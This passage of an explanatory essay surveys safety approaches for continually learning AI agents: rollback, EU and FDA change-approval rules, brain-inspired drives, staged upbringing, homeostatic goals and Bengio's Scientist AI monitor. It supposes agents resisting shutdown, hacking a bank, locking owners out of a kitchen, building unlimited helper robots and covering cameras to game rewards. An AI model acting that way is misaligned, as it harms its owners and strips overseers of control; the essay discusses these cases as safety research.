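An engineer can lock a file of rules so that an agent cannot rewrite it. It is much harder to lock a rule the agent has learned, because nobody knows exactly which weights the rule depends on. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, training a model on code changed the advice it gave about marriage. Even a locked file may not be enough, since the agent's own notes can lead it to treat the rules as less important.

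Saved versions let people return to an agent that passed its tests. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent record of every change and a tested way to reverse each one. But if a robot learns a dangerous habit in March and its owner notices in June, restoring the last safe version also erases three months of useful learning. The robot may then learn the same habit again from the same household.

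Deleting only the bad memory would preserve the rest, but the agent may already have built that memory into a procedure or shared it with other agents. Chen and colleagues point out that one success proves that an attack is possible, whereas a repair must address every place where the bad influence could become active again. Restoring a saved version of the agent also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

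### Approving changes in advance

Regulators in the European Union and the United States both allow some changes to products after approval. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

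Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". But a system whose intended purpose changes counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

A 2026 EU regulation (available on EUR-Lex) amended the Act and, among other changes, revised the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems are high-risk. The line between ordinary and substantial changes still needs interpretation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, analyses it case by case, using a medical device as one example.

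The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Its final guidance on these plans for devices with AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. A plan contains the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reporting on an earlier version of the guidance). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Some other changes still require an application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

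Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and does no worse for any group of patients. The company knows what will change and how to recognise a failure.

It could not write such a plan for an agent that might learn almost anything. It could instead ask a regulator to approve a procedure that lets the agent learn anything as long as it passes certain tests, but someone would have to design tests for skills that nobody had anticipated. And if a cleaning robot taught itself to hand out medicines, its purpose would arguably have changed, in which case the EU's rules would require a new assessment.

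Some safeguards would still work for an open-ended learner because they don't depend on knowing what it has learned. A bank can refuse any payment over £50 that the owner hasn't approved, whatever led the agent to attempt it, though a capable agent might look for another way to pay. Inspectors can also keep checking whether the agent refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests, although passing would be little evidence about dangers not on the list.

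Saved versions and thorough tests are most useful if the agent is updated in batches. A company could let a copy of the agent learn for a month, test the copy, and release it only if it passed, much as Cursor already does with its model updates. But a robot that slipped on a wet floor early in the month could not use the lesson until the next release. Batch updates would also take away the main advantage of the agent that Oak Lab wants to build, which is that it learns from each experience as it arrives. If it did learn that way, it would start to differ from the version that passed the tests as soon as it was in use.

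## Could human-like instincts and upbringing make AI trustworthy?

People keep learning for decades without anyone testing them after each change, and most still treat their friends and neighbours decently. Some researchers therefore look to biology for ways to make AI trustworthy as well as capable. They want to find out what keeps people decent as they learn and build something similar into machines. Byrnes looks mainly to innate drives, while Minai puts more weight on upbringing.

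### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that teaches it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The first, the Learning Subsystem, consists of the cortex and the other parts that he thinks learn from scratch. The second, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains the instincts.

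Some instincts trigger behavior directly. When a dark shape grows quickly in the upper part of a mouse's view, which often means a diving bird, a brainstem circuit makes the mouse run. Other instincts, the innate drives, train the Learning Subsystem by acting as a reward function. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a person's might reward gaining social status, so two similar learning algorithms end up with very different skills.

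The genome can't connect an instinct to the neurons in the cortex that recognise birds, because what the animal learns determines which neurons those are. The Steering Subsystem therefore has its own simple senses, which respond to things like motion, faces and threats. It has no concept of a colleague or a reputation. Yet in an example from the Asterisk essay, a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of someone they admire.

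Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. In one of his best-developed examples, an innate circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects a little danger, such as tickling, but no serious threat. A Thought Assessor learns which thoughts occur just before laughter. Over the years, these come to include jokes and awkward silences, which the innate circuit could never recognise by itself.

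Some of the biology fits Byrnes's proposal. According to the Asterisk essay, researchers have found the laughter circuit in tickled rats, and fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send separate teaching signals. But this evidence concerns simple signals and doesn't show that human brains connect instincts to abstract ideas in the way he proposes.

### How a drive might train sympathy

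In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes asks how innate drives could lead to compassion, friendship and a sense of fairness, and also to spite. A simplified version of his answer for sympathy might work like this in a small child:

1. The child falls and scrapes a knee. The Steering Subsystem produces pain and a negative reward.
2. A Thought Assessor learns that thoughts of falling, blood and crying predict pain.
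3. The child sees their sister fall and cry. Some of the same thoughts occur, so the assessor predicts pain, although the child's own knee is fine.
4. The Steering Subsystem's own senses detect a person nearby and no injury. An innate rule responds to this combination with a smaller negative reward.
5. The child hugs the sister, she stops crying, and the unpleasant signal ends. The child becomes more likely to comfort people.

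The social drive is the rule in step 4. If that rule produced a positive reward instead, the child would learn to enjoy other people's pain.

Beren Millidge, another researcher who connects neuroscience with AI safety, doubts that the brain needs a special rule. He argues that a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will naturally respond to other people's feelings as if they were its own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. Without the rule, the child would presumably soon learn that a sister's fall doesn't hurt them. A machine might acquire some empathy just by learning to predict its rewards if Millidge is right, but otherwise somebody has to work out the rule and program it.

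A small experiment gives Byrnes some support. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes simulated agents that learn to keep their energy near a target level. Their discomfort grows as their energy moves away from the target. One agent can reach food and either eat it or carry it to a partner that can't reach any. This agent did not learn to help when it could merely observe its partner's energy, but it did when the researchers linked its energy to its partner's, so that a hungry partner made it uncomfortable too.

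In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents also learned to infer a partner's energy from its expressions. Each agent first learned how its own expressions matched its own energy, then used that relationship to estimate its partner's energy. This works when the two are built alike, but a robot and its owner are built differently. The researchers also built in the link between the agents, so the experiment shows what such a drive can do but not how to make one that recognises human needs.

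### Intelligence without the social instincts

Byrnes thinks that a generally intelligent machine would need some drives, such as curiosity and perhaps an urge to pay attention to people and language. He considers sympathy, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness optional. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

His main evidence that intelligence doesn't require social instincts is high-functioning sociopaths. They can do science, carry out elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about ethics, but ethics doesn't motivate them. He relies partly on a few people he has known, and he accepts that sociopaths have some social instincts. The example therefore shows that intelligence is compatible with very unusual social instincts, but not that it can exist without any.

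The quickest way to build a brain-like AI system is to copy how the brain learns, add curiosity, and reward whatever result the developer wants. This is dangerous because the system could learn like a person without caring about people's welfare. For example, an agent with a drive to increase a bank balance might do useful work while its abilities were fairly limited. Once it became more capable, it could take out loans or hack the bank's website, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

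Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of the cortex inspired Monty, has a similar picture of the brain but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a cortex has no goals and is no more dangerous by itself than a map. Byrnes agrees about the cortex, but points out that nobody plans to build only a cortex. A machine that does anything needs some source of goals, and its safety depends on that source. Byrnes's argument is stronger, since even Monty needs a rule for deciding where to move its sensor.

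His prediction that developers will ignore kindness until they have built such a machine is less convincing, because companies already put a lot of work into making LLMs considerate. But a company would still need to know how to give an agent a drive to be kind.

### What does the brain reward?

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes gives his impression that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, but practically none directly on what it finds rewarding. An experimenter can train a rat with cheese and electric shocks without knowing what else rewards or punishes it. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that neuroscientists understand the reward pathways for food fairly well, but poorly understand those behind affection, parental care and other social instincts.

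Neuroscientists have made some progress in identifying the circuits behind social behaviour. The Asterisk essay describes how Harvard researchers found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after a reunion. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song the bird has memorised from a tutor. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. A brain can evidently calculate rewards from what it has learned and adjust them to the social context.

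The drive that makes a lonely mouse seek company is far from honesty or fairness, and it doesn't necessarily make the mouse kind to the mice it finds. Byrnes says in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that his own examples are only a rough indication of the kind of algorithm researchers should look for. According to the Asterisk essay, testing his theory would probably require huge brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years, and even a perfect account of how human brains are steered might not apply to a superintelligent machine.

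### A roadmap from neuroscience to safety

Mineault and colleagues assess seven ways in which neuroscience could make AI safer:

- copy the brain's sensory systems to make AI more robust
- simulate whole animals, using recordings of their brains and behaviour
- simulate brains in biophysical detail, neuron by neuron
- build better models of how people think
- fine-tune AI systems on brain data
- work out the brain's reward function
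- use neuroscientists' methods to interpret artificial networks

These ideas are at very different stages. The simulated V1 filters that made image networks more robust are an early success for the first idea. Interpretability researchers already use methods familiar from neuroscience, such as finding the images that make a unit respond most strongly. Mineault's group suspects that AI researchers may already have adopted many of the useful insights. A detailed simulation of a human brain is probably many years away. When the roadmap appeared, researchers could record nearly every neuron at once only in tiny animals such as *C. elegans* and young zebrafish. In a mouse, they had recorded at most about a million of its roughly 70 million neurons.

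Working out the reward function would help Byrnes's plan most. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what reward would explain a given behaviour. But several rewards can explain the same behaviour. A man who gives to charity in public may want to help, to be admired or to feel less guilty. The method has also so far worked only on small problems.

Brain recordings might narrow the choice. Dopamine neurons seem to signal how much better or worse things went than expected, which is the error in the standard learning rule for value functions. If researchers could measure that error and both of the brain's estimates, they could rearrange the rule to find the reward:

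reward = error + old estimate − γ × estimate for the next situation

If the error is 2, the old estimate is 5, the next estimate is 4 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 2 + 5 − 3.6 = 3.4. In practice, different dopamine neurons carry different signals, and these signals change with the animal's internal state. A person's rewards also change over a lifetime.

Minai welcomes the roadmap's aim but thinks its methods are too ambitious, because simulating a human or even a rodent from brain data would be prohibitively difficult. He would rather imitate biology more abstractly, including the way children grow up.

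### Raising an AI system in stages

Companies mostly teach an LLM to behave after pretraining. Minai compares this to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves but already has vast knowledge. He thinks this training leaves harmful tendencies under "a thin veneer of civility", and that unusual situations or deliberate tricks can bring them out.

Children learn values in stages suited to what they can understand and do at the time. In Minai's example, a child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult. Owners also house-train a puppy before its behaviour becomes too complex. Minai would train AI agents in stages of increasing complexity, teaching suitable values at each stage. He hopes the values would become so ingrained that the agent would find violating them "mentally intolerable".

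A household robot might first learn not to pull things out of people's hands, then to respect closed doors, and only later to handle money and private messages. That way, it would never have a dangerous ability before it had the restraint to go with it. However, Minai hasn't tested the idea, and he accepts that even deeply held values may fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people.

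Upbringing may also depend on instincts. Praise, shame and sympathy work on most children because they already care about these things. If Byrnes is right, a robot without such instincts could grow up in a loving family and learn only which actions its owners notice and punish.

Evidence from LLMs gives some support for starting early. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues compared models that learned good behaviour during pretraining with models that learned it afterwards. In the most successful version, a program labelled the pretraining text as good or bad, and the researchers later asked the model to write the good kind. This method produced up to ten times less undesirable text than ordinary pretraining, and worked much better than following it with fine-tuning. But the lessons were simple, such as avoiding offensive language and not revealing personal information, and the models learned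 everything in one phase, not in stages.

The content of the lessons matters too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the lessons were about other people's choices. Training on documents about the company's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

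This is a little like the difference between teaching a child why stealing is wrong and punishing the child for taking biscuits from one particular tin. It also suggests that values an LLM learns from human text need not be as superficial as Minai fears. However, Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026, in a discussion of the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

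Lindsey's remark supports Minai's account of the problem more than his proposed solution, because nobody has shown that a staged upbringing would generalise better. An agent that learned its values early would also have to keep them. SEAgent refused harmful instructions until it practised using a computer, and Minai does not explain in his proposal how a robot would retain its first lessons through years of later ones.

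### Goals with an upper limit

Biology also suggests a different kind of goal, one that can be satisfied. Animals keep many quantities, such as body temperature and water, close to a set level, which biologists call homeostasis. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person, but much less so after three glasses. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents usually try to get as much as possible of something that stays just as rewarding however much they have.

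Suppose a household robot has to keep a cupboard stocked, ideally with ten tins of food. Its designers could reward it for every tin, or penalise it by the square of the difference between the number of tins and ten.

| Tins in the cupboard | Maximising reward: number of tins | Homeostatic reward: −(tins − 10)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −980,100 |

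The maximising robot might fill the house with tins because it always gains from another one, while the homeostatic robot has a good reason to stop at ten.

It could still seek power. If it estimates a 1% chance that someone will empty the cupboard, its expected loss is 1% of 100, or 1 point. It could avoid that by locking everyone out of the kitchen, including its owner. It could also build a second robot to guard the tins and not give that robot a limit.

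Most agents would have several such goals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* calls balancing objectives "a basic competency for all animals" but a serious difficulty for AI. Programmers usually add the objectives together with fixed weights, so a large gain in one can make up for a disaster in another. An animal, by contrast, can't make up for a lack of water by eating more food.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested whether standard algorithms can learn goals of this kind. Agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid. When they only had to eat as much as possible, agents trained with DQN, a common form of Q-learning, scored about 19.9, the same as a hand-written program. When they also had to avoid eating too little or too much, they scored about −91 after a million training steps, no better than an agent that moved at random. The hand-written program scored 8.2, so the task was possible.

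LLMs can make similar mistakes even when they are given the rules. In *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), models had to keep one or two quantities near a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two, both models sometimes behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far past its target. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and by the end the quantity was 10,978 above the target. In the second-to-last step, the model earned 325 points for adding 325 units and lost almost 110,000 because the quantity was so far above the target.

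Another task had two totals with no upper limit, but adding to either one earned less as it grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent about 90 steps adding only to the first total, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. By then, adding 10 units to the second total would have earned nearly seven times as much as adding them to the first.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were partly copying their own recent actions instead of responding to the results. They chose these runs to illustrate failures and did not report how often the failures happened. Both models are small and old, so leading models may do much better. But the runs show that an agent can keep exceeding a limit even when it is told to stay within it and penalised for going over.

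### Human-like may not mean trustworthy

Human brains are an odd model for safe AI, because people lie, fight wars and seek power over one another. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge this and propose to copy selected properties, such as the capacity for cooperation, and leave out the harmful ones. Byrnes would also edit the human drives before building them into an AI. Separating the good properties from the harmful ones may be difficult if the same mechanisms produce both. In the example of the two children, sympathy and cruelty differ only in the sign of one reward. People also feel much more sympathy for friends than for enemies, and someone would have to decide whether to keep that difference.

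Sympathy can work as designed and still not lead to help. A person upset by a charity's advertisement can help or change the channel. A robot that felt uncomfortable whenever it saw someone in distress might also learn to look away, just as a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover its camera.

Caring about people is also different from obeying them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has become more hopeful about alignment because a baby can strongly influence a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful. The Asterisk essay suggests that Byrnes's theory could turn this idea into a research programme. But a loving mother also overrules her child when she takes away scissors or sets a bedtime. An AI system with a strong maternal instinct might resist being switched off because it believed people needed it.

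Even with a faithful copy of human instincts, an AI would be a very different kind of being. Minai points out that AI agents would not have kinship ties like an animal's, would not age and die on the same timescale, and could copy and modify their own minds. Most people depend on others for food, company and help when they are ill, so they have reasons to behave well even when they feel little sympathy. An agent that could run a thousand copies of itself would have fewer of those reasons, so its good behavior would depend more on its instincts.

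Minai expects that making agents more like animals would help people and machines understand each other, but it might also make people too trusting. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire emergency with artificial smoke, in which a robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly. The robot did not even look much like a person. If a robot winced, apologised and seemed guilty, its owner might reasonably interpret those signs as they would in a friend, and be wrong about what caused them.

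### An AI system that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks it is safer not to build human-like agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world but have no goals of its own. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of confident assertions.

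A Scientist AI would treat what people say as evidence to explain, not as speech to imitate. If a patient says the pain has gone, that may be true, or the patient may be lying in order to go home. An LLM trained to imitate people might learn to tell such lies, whereas a Scientist AI should estimate how likely the patient is to be lying.

Bengio's group also suggests using the Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the probability was above a limit that people had set. For example, if the kitchen robot planned to swing a knife past a child, and the Scientist AI estimated a 3% probability of serious harm, a limit of one in a million would block the plan.

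This is nearly the opposite of biologically inspired self-learning. It keeps the observer, which Dupoux and colleagues call System A, and removes the part that learns by acting. That would avoid rewards and drives, but people or other machines would have to run the experiments that separate causes from coincidences. Its advice could also be dangerous. If a person kept asking which action would make the most money and carried out each answer, it would become part of an agent. And it could approve a harmful plan if its theories were wrong, a weakness it shares with LeCun's guardrails.

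A Scientist AI would suit research and safety checks better than housework. Companies that want robots and software assistants to act for people would still need agents and would have to decide what motivates them.

### Could such a machine be harmed?

If engineers gave a machine signals that worked like pain, fear or loneliness, they might create a being whose interests count morally. The simulated agents that shared food had a "discomfort" that was just the square of a number, and few people would call that suffering. But the more closely a system resembled the human Steering Subsystem, the harder it would be to dismiss the possibility that it suffers. Nobody knows which features of a brain make suffering possible, so nobody can say which systems would be capable of it.

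Developers already disagree about whether to protect the welfare of LLMs, which have no such drives by design. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. According to Business Standard, in October 2026 the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, which applies only in extreme cases. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", because models taught in training that their welfare matters would be very hard to control.

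Anthropic's policy guards against mistreating something that can suffer, while Suleyman wants to avoid giving a machine a reason to resist people. Human-like drives would make both worries more serious. Minai counts self-preservation among the most basic drives of any generally intelligent agent. An agent that feared being switched off might have a stronger claim to protection, and it might also be more likely to resist people.

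Many of the proposed safety measures would also become ethically doubtful, such as erasing an agent's memories, restoring an earlier version of it, or provoking it in tests to see whether it misbehaves. Dupoux and colleagues propose simulating millions of lifetimes. If the simulated agents could feel pain, most of them would have suffered only to show which designs to discard.
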